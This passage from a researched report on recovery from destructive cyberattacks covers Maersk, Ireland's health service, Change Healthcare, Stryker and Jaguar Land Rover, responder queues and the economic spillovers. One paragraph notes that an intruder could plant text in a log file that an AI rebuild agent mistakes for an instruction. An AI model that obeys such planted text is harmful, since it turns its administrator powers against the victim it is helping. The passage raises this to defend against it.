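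T can even contain a back door, as long as the back door doesn't recognise A's source code and tamper with it. Wheeler showed in his 2009 doctoral thesis that the method works on GCC, a large compiler in everyday use, and that it detects a deliberately corrupted compiler. The answer is partial because a match proves only that the compiler corresponds to its source. Someone still has to read the source, and the processor running the test could be compromised.

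Few victims will need to go this far. An attacker with a stolen password has much easier ways in than corrupting a compiler, and a shipping company couldn't compile Windows anyway, because it doesn't have the source code. Software makers and governments can do these checks in advance, so that a company rebuilding its systems has software it can reasonably trust.

### What AI can speed up

AI models should help most with the reading and writing in a rebuild. They can search logs for the first sign of an intruder, analyse malware, work out from configuration files which systems rely on which, and write the scripts that set up new machines. They could also read paper forms and flag the ones that conflict, but people would still have to do physical checks, such as counting containers.

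Much of Maersk's delay came from physical tasks that an AI model could not have done, such as carrying a hard drive out of West Africa and finding more USB sticks. If half of the nine days spent on the identity system had been analysis, and AI had made that ten times faster, the job would still have taken about five days. An offline copy of the system in a safe near headquarters would probably have saved more time, and Maersk could have made one in 2016.

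Managers also have to decide which customers wait and when a system is safe enough to reconnect. A model can estimate the risks, but a person has to be responsible if medicine spoils or the malware returns. Heaton notes that the NCSC's guidance describes victims feeling sick, as if punched in the stomach. People in that state may approve any recommendation from a model that sounds confident, so it makes sense to settle the main priorities before an attack.

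An AI agent that rebuilds systems needs an administrator's powers, which makes it dangerous if it makes a mistake or someone misleads it. For example, an intruder could plant text in a log file that the agent mistakes for an instruction. It is safer to let the agent read copies of the evidence and propose changes for a person to approve. Neither the agent nor staff should work on the only surviving copy of any data.

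The company may be unable to reach its AI service. Staff often log in through their employer's identity system, which has failed. The service may be under attack too, or the internet connection may be unsafe. Sending the service the company's logs and settings also gives an outsider a detailed map of the network. AI companies could lend defenders their best models in a crisis, as the signatories of August's open letter asked, but this will help only victims who can connect safely.

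An open-weight model on a computer that is never online avoids most of these problems. The company would have to download the model in advance, buy hardware powerful enough to run it, and keep the model's hash on paper to confirm later that nobody has changed the file. The model would be some months behind the best available, which matters less for reading logs than for finding new flaws. Staff would need to practise using it on an old backup.

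## How long recovery has taken

Most other large victims of destructive malware have taken longer than Maersk's three months to recover fully, although several provided a reduced service from the first day.

### Thirteen recoveries

The table shows days from the attack or, for Marks and Spencer, from the day the company announced it. Notes in brackets show what had been restored by then. "Unknown" means there is no reliable public figure.

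| Victim | Damage | Machines or sites affected | Days to minimum service | Days to core restoration | Days to full recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Aramco, August 2012 | Wiper | About 30,000 computers | 0 (oil production never stopped) | 11 | About 150 |
| English health service, May 2017 | Ransomware (WannaCry) | At least 80 NHS trusts and 595 GP practices | Unknown | 7 (major incident over) | Unknown |
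| Merck, June 2017 | Wiper (NotPetya) | Over 40,000 computers | About 31 (packaging) | Unknown | More than 187 |
| Colonial Pipeline, May 2021 | Ransomware in business computers | 5,500 miles of pipeline | 5 | 8 | Months |
| Ireland's health service, May 2021 | Ransomware | Over 70,000 devices | Varied by service | More than 31 | More than 130 |
| Costa Rica's finance ministry, April 2022 | Ransomware | Unknown | Unknown | About 56 (tax filing) | Unknown |
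| British Library, October 2023 | Ransomware, servers destroyed | Unknown | 79 (searchable catalogue) | Unknown | More than 365 |
| Kyivstar, December 2023 | Wiper | Thousands of servers, 24 million customers | 1 | 8 | Unknown |
| Change Healthcare, February 2024 | Ransomware | Unknown | 15 (pharmacy claims) | More than 70 | About 270 or more |
| Synnovis, June 2024 | Ransomware | Laboratories serving south-east London | Unknown | Several months | Unknown |
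| Marks and Spencer, April 2025 | Ransomware | Unknown | 0 (shops stayed open) | 49 (online orders) | 111 (click and collect) |
| Asahi, September 2025 | Ransomware | Japanese operations | 3 (brewing) | About 65 (electronic orders) | More than 120 (forecast) |
| Stryker, March 2026 | Wiped machines | 40,000 laptops | 4 (some manual orders) | 21 to 29 | About 200 (forecast) |

Most of these figures come from company statements, filings and official reviews, and some are more reliable than others. Aramco announced after 11 days that its main internal networks were working again, but Chris Kubecka, a consultant who helped it rebuild, said it took about five months to return to normal. Merck told investors that a backlog of orders would still reduce its sales in 2018.

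In six of the thirteen cases, minimum service returned within five days or never stopped. Most of these organisations did physical work that could go on without office computers. Asahi, for example, could still brew beer, and its staff took orders by telephone and fax. Services that consist of handling information, such as insurance claims or a library catalogue, took longer to return because people can't do enough of that work by hand. Minimum service took 15 days to return at Change Healthcare and 79 days at the British Library.

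Core restoration took 7 to 11 days in the four fastest cases and at least three weeks in the others. The median of the eleven cases with an estimate is between 31 and 49 days, depending on when Ireland's health service reached that point. Full recovery took at least three and a half months in every case with a figure.

### Ireland's health service, which received the key

The Health Service Executive (HSE) runs Ireland's public health services from about 4,000 locations. In March 2021 an employee opened a malicious spreadsheet attached to an email. The intruder spent eight weeks inside the network, took over administrators' accounts and ran ransomware at 1 a.m. on 14 May. The HSE then switched off all its systems, including those the ransomware had not reached. Doctors went back to pen and paper, and five radiotherapy centres stopped treatment.

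The attackers demanded almost $20 million. The government refused to pay, but six days later the attackers posted a link to a decryption key. According to the Irish Comptroller and Auditor General's *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022), the security firm Mandiant confirmed that the attackers' tool worked, took it apart and built a new one. This was presumably to avoid running a criminal's program on hospital computers. Technicians then had to load the new tool onto each machine.

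PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), commissioned by the board of Ireland's Health Service Executive (HSE), records the pace of recovery. The HSE released its recovery procedure on 24 May. By 14 June it had decrypted about 47 per cent of its servers and restored about half of its applications. It finished decrypting the servers on 21 September, 130 days after the attack, when 1,075 of its 1,087 applications were working. The first 47 per cent of servers took three weeks and the rest took 14, so the work slowed to about a quarter of its early speed. A forecast based on the first three weeks would have put completion in early July.

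Recovery was delayed partly because the HSE had no list of which clinical systems to restore first, so its teams could not begin with the most important ones. It also had no register of its equipment. Its backups were mainly on disks and tapes, and restoring from them would have taken much longer than decryption. Because the HSE copied data to offline tape only occasionally, PwC thought it highly likely that some data would have been permanently lost without the decryption key.

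The Stack reported that the HSE had no written plans for recovering its IT from an attack this wide, except for its identity system. The HSE recovered that system within days, while most other systems took weeks or months. The plan may explain the faster recovery, though one case can't prove it.

Security checks took time too. Hospitals where the intruder had been active had to pass three "gateways". The first restored a hospital's internal systems without the internet, the second allowed certain internet services, and the third returned the hospital to normal. Mandiant looked for traces of the intruder before it let a hospital reconnect. The last hospital finished on 10 September.

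Even then, staff had to enter months of paper records, and the HSE reported that it could not retrieve some data at all. It never worked out how much staff time this took. PwC considered the attack relatively simple, because the intruder used well-known methods, didn't try to destroy data on a large scale and left medical devices alone. Recovery took 130 days despite this, and even though the HSE received the decryption key without paying.

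### Change Healthcare, a supplier that everyone shared

Change Healthcare, part of the American insurance group UnitedHealth, passes claims and payments between insurers and the country's hospitals, doctors and pharmacies. It handles about 15 billion transactions a year. On 12 February 2024 intruders used a stolen password to enter through a remote-access portal that did not require a second proof of identity. They ran ransomware nine days later, and UnitedHealth disconnected the company's systems from outside networks.

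UnitedHealth's chief executive, Andrew Witty, explained the slow recovery to Congress that May. The ransomware had locked the backups along with the main systems, because the two were not properly separated. Services in the cloud came back quickly, but those in Change's older data centres did not. Although Witty had authorised a ransom of $22 million, the company decided to build a new network instead of trusting the old one. It also replaced thousands of laptops and changed its passwords and keys.

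Pharmacy claims were working again after 15 days, and the company began restoring its medical claims software after 26. Ten weeks after the attack, payments were still at 86 per cent of their earlier level. The main claims clearing service was not fully restored until November, about nine months after the attack.

Thousands of organisations whose own computers were undamaged also had to recover. A hospital could send its claims through a competitor of Change, but it first had to connect its software to the new company and enrol with each insurer, which often took weeks. In an American Hospital Association survey that March, 94 per cent of hospitals reported financial harm. Many had disconnected from Change to protect themselves and wanted evidence from outside security firms before reconnecting, so a service could still have few users after UnitedHealth had repaired it.

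The same thing happened on a smaller scale in 2026 to Acquia, an American company that hosts websites. According to DysruptionHub's *Acquia tells customers to replace security keys after cyberattack* (2026), Acquia had restored its main cloud tools by 2 December, but its customers still had to replace their security keys and reconnect the services that publish changes to their sites. Customers may only be starting their own recovery when a supplier announces that it has recovered.

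### Stryker in 2026

On 11 March 2026 attackers wiped computers across Stryker, an American maker of implants and surgical equipment. *Stryker operations fully restored after cyberattack* (Whooley, 2026) reports that Handala, a group linked to Iran, claimed to have erased more than 200,000 systems, servers and mobile devices. Stryker's chief executive, Kevin Lobo, gave a figure of 40,000 laptops, according to Healthcare Dive. Handala's figure covers more kinds of machine, and the group had good reason to exaggerate.

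Stryker's *Customer Updates* (2026) records the company's recovery almost day by day. By the fourth day, sales staff were taking some orders by hand. Stryker gave priority to the ordering and shipping systems that customers depend on directly. Whooley reports that electronic ordering and most manufacturing were back by late March. According to MarketBeat, Lobo said all factories were working as of the week of 1 April. The company declared itself fully operational on 9 April.

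For several days during its recovery from the attack, Stryker told customers that it had found no malware. On 23 March it said that investigators had found a malicious file, which the intruder had used to run commands and hide activity. The file could not spread, so the mistake seems to have done little harm. But a company that rebuilds based on its first findings may miss something the intruder left, which is one reason careful investigators work slowly.

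Distrust also spread to systems that still worked. Stryker's LIFENET service, which ambulance crews use to send heart readings to hospitals, ran normally throughout, but some hospitals or their software suppliers seem to have stopped sending data through it. On 20 March Stryker obtained a letter from the security firm Palo Alto Networks that customers could take as evidence that the incident was contained.

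Factories that are running again still have to make up for lost production. If a company loses 21 days of output and then makes 10 per cent more than usual, it will need 210 days to catch up. Stryker's real figures are not public, but its experience was similar. MedTech Dive reports that Lobo expected the backlog to reach a "manageable level" only by the end of September. Hospitals had also postponed operations, and Becker's Hospital Review's *Stryker takes temporary financial hit from cyberattack* quotes the finance chief as expecting them to take place over the following three quarters.

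A larger manufacturing stoppage began in December. AsiaOne's *Cyberattacks hamper Asia Inc, from factory floors to IPOs* (2026) reported on 7 December that LG Energy Solution, a South Korean company that makes batteries for Tesla, had halted production at home and abroad. InternetUA's *Хвиля кібератак в Азії призвела до зупинення заводів LG, скасування IPO* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Reuters report, said that all 15 of the company's plants stopped and seven soon restarted, with no date for the rest.

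### How much time distrust adds

On 19 July 2024 the security firm CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. No attack was involved, and CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. It soon published a fix, which was to start each machine in a restricted mode and delete one file. Technicians often had to do this by hand, and on encrypted machines they first had to look up a long recovery key. Even so, 97 per cent of the affected software was running again within six days and about 99 per cent within ten.

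Delta Air Lines had one of the worst recoveries. Its chief executive, Ed Bastian, said staff had to reset 40,000 servers by hand, and the airline cancelled about 7,000 flights before its schedule returned to normal on the sixth day. Stryker lost 40,000 laptops and took three to four weeks to restore its core systems. The difference of two to three weeks probably overstates how much time distrust adds to a recovery, because Stryker's machines had been wiped and needed new software, while Delta's only needed one file removed.

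The attackers who struck Ireland's Health Service Executive also entered the Department of Health's network. A monitoring firm noticed them the day before they tried to run the ransomware, and a security tool prevented most of the damage, but the department still shut down its email and other services while it investigated. According to the Comptroller and Auditor General, staff got their email back on 20 May, six days after the attempt. The government office that runs shared computer services for ministries did not let the department reconnect to them until 14 June, a month after the attempt, once it had met the office's security requirements.

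England's health service had a similar but shorter disruption in May 2017, when WannaCry, a self-spreading ransomware program, reached computers in about 150 countries. It exploited a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched two months earlier. A British researcher, Marcus Hutchins, stopped most of its spread within hours by registering a web address that the program checked before doing any damage. The National Audit Office, which examines public spending, found that WannaCry had infected 34 English NHS trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and other services. Another 46 reported disruption without being infected, some because they had received no central advice and had shut down email and other systems as a precaution. The health service ended its major incident after a week, partly because people soon knew what the malware did and how to stop it.

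In the CrowdStrike outage, a technician who deleted the faulty file knew the machine was safe. There is no such simple test after a break-in, so investigators look for traces of the intruder and can never be quite sure they have found them all. A clear early account of what an attack did and did not affect could therefore save a victim as much time as a larger repair team.

### What goes with a faster recovery

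The fastest recoveries mostly happened where the attack did not reach the systems that deliver the service. Colonial's ransomware was in its business computers, and Aramco's oil wells and refineries ran on separate networks. Stryker's connected hospital products ran on other companies' clouds or on customers' own equipment, so Stryker never had to repair them. This is partly luck, but an organisation can make it more likely by keeping its vital systems separate from its office network.

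Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator, recovered unusually quickly. Intruders who had been inside its systems for months destroyed thousands of its servers, but it restored all its main services in eight days. Its engineers had spent nearly two years repairing a telephone network in wartime, which may have helped.

Beaumont Hospital in Dublin, which noticed the intruder before the ransomware ran, blocked access to its systems and so had much less to repair than hospitals that noticed nothing. The HSE had also received warnings, including an email from its antivirus supplier the day before the ransomware ran, but did not begin an investigation.

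A victim also needs working computers to restore its data to. The British Library had safe copies of its digital collections, but the attackers had destroyed servers, and much of its old software could not run on secure new ones. In its review of the attack, the library named this lack of usable infrastructure as the main obstacle. Organisations usually test their backups by restoring them to machines they already have, which would not reveal this problem.

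Paying a ransom has a poor record of speeding up recovery. Colonial Pipeline paid about $4.4 million for a decryption tool that was so slow that the company kept using its own backups. The attackers gave Ireland's Health Service Executive (HSE) a decryption key for free, and it saved a lot of time, but only because the HSE had outside experts to make it safe and an identity system that was already running.

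Thirteen cases are too few to tell these causes apart. Organisations with separate networks also tend to have better monitoring and more staff, and the attacks differed greatly in severity.

### Planned and achieved times

Continuity plans usually set a "recovery time objective" for each system, the longest it may stay down. In 2024 the data-backup company Cohesity surveyed more than 3,100 IT and security managers. Some 98 per cent said their objective after a cyberattack was one day or less, but only 2 per cent said they could recover their data and business processes that fast. Cohesity sells recovery products, so it benefits from such findings, though the managers were reporting their own organisations' shortfall. Under international standards, the central systems of finance, such as those that settle payments between banks, should aim to resume within two hours of a disruption.

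None of the thirteen victims restored its core systems in a day. PwC found that the attack on the HSE lasted far longer than the organisation first expected. For the first few days, Change Healthcare's parent company told customers that the disruption would last "at least through the day".

One reason for the gap is that planners set a recovery time for each system as if the others were working. Suppose a company has 300 systems and one team can restore any of them in four hours. Any system that fails alone can therefore be restored within a one-day target. If all 300 fail together, restoring them takes 1,200 team-hours. Five teams working ten hours a day would need 24 days, even if no system had to wait for another and nobody had to look for an intruder.

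Official advice has begun to assume longer outages. In 2023 the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, told them to prepare to run without vital technology for four weeks or more. In October 2025 the NCSC's Richard Horne urged every organisation to plan for working without its IT and for rebuilding it "at pace" (Griffin, 2025, *Prepare to work without IT at all, warns UK cyber chief*). A four-week plan would have lasted until core systems were restored in perhaps five of the eleven cases with an estimate, and a ten-week plan would have been long enough in most of them.

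### How far the cases can be trusted

Attacks tend to become famous because they were severe. The NCSC ranked only 18 of the 429 incidents it handled in the period covered by its 2025 review as "highly significant", according to the BBC's *Cyber attack contingency plans should be put on paper, firms told*. Few people have heard of the August 2026 attack on Park Dental Partners, an American group of dental practices, which interrupted care for a day and a half, according to the company's account in DysruptionHub's *Park Dental Partners canceled appointments after cyberattack* (2026). In a survey by another security vendor, described in BriefGlance's *Cyberattacks Paralyze Firms for Weeks, New Report Reveals* (2026), 57 per cent of security chiefs said recovery took more than four and a half days. Four and a half days is much shorter than most of the core restorations in the table.

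Medium-sized victims can also take a long time to recover. An attack in February 2026 closed the University of Mississippi Medical Center's clinics until March, according to Comparitech's *Q1 ransomware roundup*. That summer, another American health system, AnMed, still had 10 facilities closed a week after a cyberattack. An expert cited in *10 AnMed facilities remain closed a week after cyberattack* (Hughes, 2026) considered long recoveries a problem across the industry.

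The table also leaves out organisations that never recovered, so it makes destructive attacks look milder than they are. KNP, a British transport firm, closed after criminals encrypted its systems in 2023, although it had been spending £120,000 a year on cyber security and insurance. Small firms may be particularly likely never to recover. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, cite a British government survey in which only 32 per cent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. They expect cheaper attacks to reach many more organisations of this kind.

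Nearly all the cases concern office computers and data centres, so they are a poor guide to how long damaged industrial equipment takes to repair. On 29 December 2025 attackers struck wind and solar farms in Poland and a plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report 2025* called the attacks purely destructive and noted that public reports rarely describe attacks that reach both office systems and industrial equipment. The UAE Cyber Security Council's *Wiper Malware Campaign Targeting Multiple Sectors* (2026) warned in April that a wiper had already damaged organisations in the region, but the victims remain anonymous and no recovery times have been published.

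Victims also decide when to call their systems "restored", and a company with shareholders and anxious customers will want to announce this early. Stryker said it was "fully operational" in April but was still working through its backlog in the summer. Ireland's health service counted its servers as decrypted after 130 days, but staff still had records to enter. Full recovery, including clearing the backlog, therefore probably took longer than the published times.

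Nearly every victim in the table had a lot of outside help. The HSE had help from Mandiant and from Ireland's army, police and National Cyber Security Centre, and it borrowed another firm's offices for its first crisis room. Stryker had specialists from Palo Alto Networks and was in close contact with the FBI, CISA and the White House. UnitedHealth brought in several security firms and could afford to buy new equipment immediately. The published recovery times come from periods when such help was available.

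## Why recovery slows when many organisations are hit at once

If an attack disabled thousands of organisations at once, most would have to wait for the kind of outside help that Stryker and Ireland's health service got within days. The victims would need the same specialists and equipment. They would also depend on services that other victims provide, and many would share a supplier that had failed too.

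### The queue for help

In its *CI Fortify* guidance for operators of critical infrastructure, the Australian Signals Directorate expects them to compete in a crisis for equipment makers, engineering firms that connect industrial systems, incident responders, and even fuel and chemicals.

Suppose it takes 40 responder-weeks of work to rebuild one victim, so a team of 20 responders finishes in two weeks. If 1,000 organisations fall victim together and the country has 2,000 responders, they can form 100 teams and help 100 victims at a time. The first 100 victims recover after two weeks, the next 100 after four, and the last 100 after

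1,000 × 40 ÷ 2,000 = 20 weeks.

The average victim recovers after 11 weeks. It waits nine weeks for a team, and the rebuild still takes two. The table shows how this changes under different conditions.

| Condition | Average recovery (weeks) | Last recovery (weeks) |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 11 | 20 |
| Easy cases first, if half need 20 responder-weeks and half need 60 | 8.5 | 20 |
| Twice as many responders | 6 | 10 |
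| Preparation halves the work for every victim | 5.5 | 10 |
| Half the victims need no outside help | 6 for the others | 10 |
| Both kinds of preparation | 3 for the others | 5 |

Triage changes who waits without reducing the total work. If the 100 most essential victims, such as power companies and hospitals, go first, they all recover in two weeks, and everyone else waits an average of 12 weeks instead of 11. The extra week seems justified. Taking the easy cases first lowers the average wait, but the hard cases then take an average of 14 weeks. This may conflict with putting essential services first, because a power company is probably a hard case.

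Teams could also restore every victim to minimum service before completing any full rebuilds. If minimum service takes 10 of the 40 responder-weeks needed for each full rebuild, every victim has it within five weeks. Otherwise, the last victim would wait more than 18 weeks for it. However, the average wait for a full rebuild rises from 11 weeks to 13.25, even if teams lose no time by visiting each victim twice.

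Doubling the number of responders helps a lot, but a country can't do it in the middle of an attack, since experienced people would have to stop work to train the new ones. Borrowing responders from abroad works only if other countries don't need them. Even a country with enough responders in total may have too few with a particular skill. If 300 plants each need four weeks from a specialist in one type of industrial controller, and the country has 100 such specialists, restoring all the plants takes 12 weeks however many general responders there are.

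A victim that has prepared to rebuild its own systems shortens the wait for everyone behind it in the queue. It frees 40 responder-weeks, which moves each of them forward by 40 ÷ 2,000 = 0.02 weeks, or a little over three hours. With about 500 victims behind it on average, the total saving is ten weeks of waiting. The victim itself saves about nine weeks if its own staff can rebuild its systems in two weeks. Roughly half the benefit therefore goes to other organisations, so a company that considers only its own interests will prepare too little.

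The Australian guidance advises operators to make sure they can isolate their systems and begin recovery without outside help, and to check whether their support contracts give them priority. Priority helps less when many of the customers who have it are hit at once. A security firm with ten teams can sell priority service to 200 customers and keep its promise in any ordinary year, but not in a week when 50 of them call. Such contracts also favour the customers who paid for priority, who may not be the ones the public needs most.

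Equipment can run out too. Maersk alone had trouble finding enough USB sticks. If 100 companies each decided to replace 40,000 laptops, the number Stryker lost, they would need four million. Manufacturers ship only four or five million PCs a week worldwide, and most already have buyers. Reinstalling software on the old machines avoids this shortage, unless the malware has reached their firmware.

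### Services that need each other

Telephone exchanges and mobile masts need electricity. Most have batteries or generators, but these last for hours or days. A power company restarting its network needs telephones and data links to find out which lines are live and to direct its crews. If the restart takes two days and the masts' batteries last eight hours, the crews lose contact before they finish, and the masts stay without power as a result. The power company can avoid this by using its own radio system, which grid operators check when they rehearse a restart.

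In the early 2000s Yacov Haimes, an engineer at the University of Virginia, and his colleagues developed a way to calculate how such losses spread, called the inoperability input-output model. It adapts the economist Wassily Leontief's accounts of what each industry buys from the others. The model is

q = A∗q + c.

Here q lists each sector's inoperability, the share of normal output it has lost, from 0 (working normally) to 1 (completely stopped). The list c gives the share each sector loses directly from the attack. The table A∗ describes how sectors depend on each other. Its entry in row i and column j is the share of output that sector i loses for each unit of inoperability in sector j. The equation adds each sector's direct loss to the losses it suffers through the others.

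Take two sectors, power (1) and telecoms (2). An attack directly stops 20 per cent of power output and does nothing to telecoms. Power loses half of whatever share telecoms loses, and telecoms loses 0.4 of whatever share power loses:

q₁ = 0.2 + 0.5q₂
q₂ = 0.4q₁

Substituting the second equation into the first gives q₁ = 0.2 + 0.2q₁, so q₁ = 0.25 and q₂ = 0.10. The initial 20 per cent loss in power has grown to 25 per cent and caused a 10 per cent loss in telecoms. Adding up the losses round by round gives the same totals. The initial loss in power causes an 8 per cent loss in telecoms, which causes a further 4 per cent loss in power, which causes a further 1.6 per cent loss in telecoms, and so on in ever smaller amounts.

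The direct loss grows by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − 0.5 × 0.4) = 1.25. Stronger dependence raises this factor steeply. If the two coefficients were 0.9 and 0.8, the factor would be about 3.6, and the same attack would stop 71 per cent of power output.

Haimes and his colleagues later added time to the basic equation by assuming that, in each period, each sector closes part of the gap between its present loss and the loss the equation implies. Suppose the attack is over, so c is zero, and each sector closes half the gap every week. If power did not depend on telecoms, its loss would fall from 25 per cent to 12.5, 6.3, 3.1 and 1.6 per cent. With the two sectors dependent on each other as above, it falls to 15, 10, 7 and 5 per cent. The loss after four weeks is about three times as large because each sector's remaining loss slows the other's recovery.

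The model also leaves out stocks and substitution, so its estimates of early losses are too high. A hospital with a full fuel tank loses nothing in the first days of a power cut, and a shop whose broadband fails may take payments over a mobile network. But analysts usually estimate the coefficients from what industries spend, which can make the model underestimate dependence. A factory may spend very little on its internet connection yet be unable to ship anything without it.

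The model's linearity is a less obvious weakness, but it matters more for a mass attack. It means that the losses from two attacks on the same day are the sum of the losses from each. If the attack also stopped 20 per cent of telecoms directly, the losses would be 37.5 per cent in power and 35 per cent in telecoms, the same as the total from two separate attacks. The equation does not account for queues for responders or for alternative suppliers that have failed too.

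### Suppliers that fail together

Companies often keep a second supplier in case the first fails. If each has a 1 per cent chance of failing in a given year and the two are independent, both will fail in the same year about once in 10,000 years. But suppose half of each supplier's risk comes from a cloud provider they both use. The chance that both fail is then at least 0.5 per cent a year, about 50 times higher. The customer may not know that its two suppliers use the same provider.

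How quickly organisations recover from a shared failure depends partly on whether the supplier can publish a repair that customers apply themselves. Recovery can be quick if one repair works for everyone, as it did after CrowdStrike's faulty update. Change Healthcare's customers, by contrast, had to wait for the company to rebuild its systems and then reconnect one by one.

### What NotPetya did to companies it never infected

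*Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, provides the best evidence on how losses spread between companies. The economists identified eight large listed companies that NotPetya hit directly, including Maersk, Merck and FedEx, whose reported losses came to $1.8 billion. They used a database of business relationships to find 233 customers and 320 suppliers of those eight. They compared the change in each one's profits after the attack with the change at companies of similar size in the same industry and country. For example, they might compare a medical equipment maker that shipped with Maersk to one that used another shipping line.

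The customers' annual operating profit fell by 1.3 percentage points of their assets, about a quarter of what a typical company in the sample earned. Crosignani and colleagues put the customers' total loss at $7.3 billion, four times the direct loss. They call this estimate conservative, but the margin of error on the 1.3 points is wide enough to allow a total from under $1 billion to about $14 billion.

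Nearly all the harm fell on customers with few alternatives. Those with one to four suppliers in the affected company's industry lost 2.9 points, while those with five or more had no measurable loss. The economists found no effect on the customers' own customers. Companies that lost profits used up cash and drew on their bank credit lines at higher interest rates, but they did not cut jobs or investment. Within six months they had added 13 to 15 per cent more new suppliers than similar companies had.

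A mass attack would remove most of what protected these customers. They could switch because the other shipping lines were still sailing, but having several suppliers does not protect a company if all of them are down. They could borrow because banks were working normally in a growing economy.

The study also found no significant harm to the eight companies' suppliers, which could often keep delivering or sell to someone else. Britain's car industry had a very different experience eight years later.

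### The Jaguar Land Rover stoppage

On 31 August 2025 attackers broke into the systems of Jaguar Land Rover (JLR), the carmaker with the most employees in Britain and one of the country's biggest exporters. The company shut down its IT systems to contain the attack, and its factories in Britain and abroad stopped production. A loose group of cybercriminals claimed responsibility, though investigators later suspected Russian involvement, according to The Star's *A US$2.5bil whodunit* (2026).

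JLR's British plants made nothing for about five weeks, losing almost 5,000 vehicles of production a week. JLR first restored what other businesses needed. On 25 September, JLR's *Statement on Cyber Incident* (2025) announced that the company had more computing capacity for invoices and was working through its overdue payments to suppliers. The warehouse that sends spare parts to dealers was also returning to full operation, so garages could keep repairing customers' cars. JLR (2026) reported that production resumed on a limited scale on 8 October and was back to normal by mid-November, about eleven weeks after the attack.

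JLR buys directly from nearly 1,000 suppliers, which in turn buy from thousands more. The Cyber Monitoring Centre (2025), a non-profit body that classifies British cyber incidents, estimated that the stoppage affected over 5,000 organisations. Suppliers cut pay, laid off staff or had them bank hours to work later, and at least one owner took out a personally backed loan to keep a business going. These suppliers often made parts that fit only JLR's cars, so they had no other buyer. Many were also small private firms, which the NotPetya study would have missed because it used data on listed companies.

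The centre estimated the cost to Britain at £1.9 billion, with a range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion, and thought the incident was the most damaging cyber event in the country's history. Most of the cost was lost output at JLR and its suppliers. Each week without production cost JLR alone £108 million in lost profit and fixed costs.

The estimate dates from October 2025 and now looks too high. The centre assumed that production would rise at a constant rate from 8 October to early January, giving a total loss equal to about 11 weeks of full production. A constant rise to mid-November gives a loss of about eight weeks. If the rest of the calculation holds, the cost was nearer £1.3 billion or £1.4 billion, below the centre's range. JLR also needed time to ship the new cars around the world, so its sales recovered later than its factories.

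JLR's accounts don't separate the full effect of the attack from the company's other problems that year. Revenue fell by 39 per cent in the last quarter of 2025, and the company made a loss of £310 million before tax and exceptional items, compared with a profit of £523 million a year earlier. But it was also dealing with American tariffs, a weaker Chinese market and the planned end of its old Jaguar models. It recorded only £64 million in direct costs from the attack that quarter. JLR says its sales to dealers rose by 61 per cent in the next quarter.

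On 28 September, before production resumed, the government announced that it would guarantee a commercial bank loan to JLR of up to £1.5 billion, repayable over five years. Such guarantees typically cover up to 80 per cent of the bank's risk, which would be £1.2 billion here (UK government, *Government backs Jaguar Land Rover with £1.5 billion loan guarantee*). The government wanted to protect 34,000 jobs at JLR and about 120,000 in the supply chain. The loan fell outside the usual criteria of the government's export credit agency, so the business secretary, Peter Kyle, had to order the agency to guarantee it (Mahajan, 2025, *UK Government Backs £1.5bn Loan Guarantee for Jaguar Land Rover*).

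MPs asked why the money went to JLR and not to the small suppliers in trouble. According to Beyond the Vote's *Letter to the Secretary of State relating to the loan guarantee* (2025), Kyle replied that this was the quickest route and that JLR understood its supply chain better than the agency, which could see only the direct suppliers. JLR alone decided whether to draw on the loan, and by 31 December, six weeks after production had returned to normal, it had borrowed nothing. The loan had therefore not paid anyone's wages, though the guarantee may have reassured JLR's banks and suppliers.

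Will Mayes, the Cyber Monitoring Centre's chief executive, contrasted the Jaguar Land Rover attack with failures that spread through shared technology. In Computer Weekly's *Jaguar Land Rover attack to cost UK £1.9bn, say cyber monitors*, he said it showed how an attack on one manufacturer could "cascade through thousands of businesses". The government could concentrate on that one manufacturer, but if 50 large companies had stopped in the same month, it would have had to decide which to support with little idea of who supplied whom.

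### Estimates for a whole economy

No country has yet had a cyberattack that stopped a large part of its economy for weeks, so estimates of the cost come from scenarios. The London insurance market Lloyd's and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies published several of the best known. *Business Blackout* (2015) imagined malware that damages 50 generators and cuts off power to 93 million people in the north-eastern United States. *Bashe Attack* (2019) imagined ransomware that spreads by email and encrypts the data of more than 600,000 companies worldwide. In 2023 Lloyd's and the centre considered an attack on a major financial payments system.

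*Interconnected and resilient* (Osman and colleagues, 2024) instead used a model of world trade in which prices change and buyers turn to other countries. The table compares these estimates with a year's output of the economy concerned, and adds JLR for scale.

| Event | Estimated loss | Rough share of one year's output |
|---|---|---|
| JLR stoppage, Britain | £1.9 billion | 0.06% |
| *Bashe Attack*, world | $85 billion to $193 billion | 0.1% to 0.2% |
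| Osman and colleagues, low-level threat, major economies | Not given in money | 0.02% to 0.25% |
| *Business Blackout*, United States | $243 billion to over $1 trillion | 1.3% to 5.5% |
| Lloyd's payments scenario, world | $3.5 trillion over five years (range $2.2 trillion to $16 trillion) | 3% (2% to 15%) |

The estimates differ mainly because different systems stop working. Losing office computers is expensive for the companies affected, but everyone else can carry on. Each of the large estimates assumes a loss of power or payments, which also stops businesses whose own computers are fine. The payments figure also adds up five years of losses, while the JLR figure covers a few months.

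Each result also depends on how easily the modellers assume people can adapt. In the severe case that Osman and colleagues modelled, China's exports to the United States fall by 24 per cent, but trade moves to other routes and countries such as India and Japan gain. This rerouting is plausible if the attack spares the ports and banks on the new routes. Lloyd's is a market for cyber insurance, so it benefits when businesses take extreme losses seriously, though this doesn't make its scenarios wrong.

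Work from 2026 says more about who would bear the losses than about how large they would be. *Who Pays?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, predicts that AI-powered attacks will cost economies billions. It suggests that small and foreign firms may lose the most, because AI companies give their best defensive models mainly to large organisations. In a mass attack, those firms would probably also be among the last to get help from responders.

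### Why the total might stay small

The JLR attack barely shows up in Britain's national accounts. According to the Office for National Statistics, vehicle production fell by 28.6 per cent in September 2025, which took 0.17 percentage points off that month's GDP. Restructuring at commercial vehicle plants caused part of the fall. The economy still grew by 0.1 per cent over the quarter. The attack was the most damaging cyber event in British history, but its effect on GDP was smaller than the average later revision to a quarterly growth figure, which is 0.28 points.

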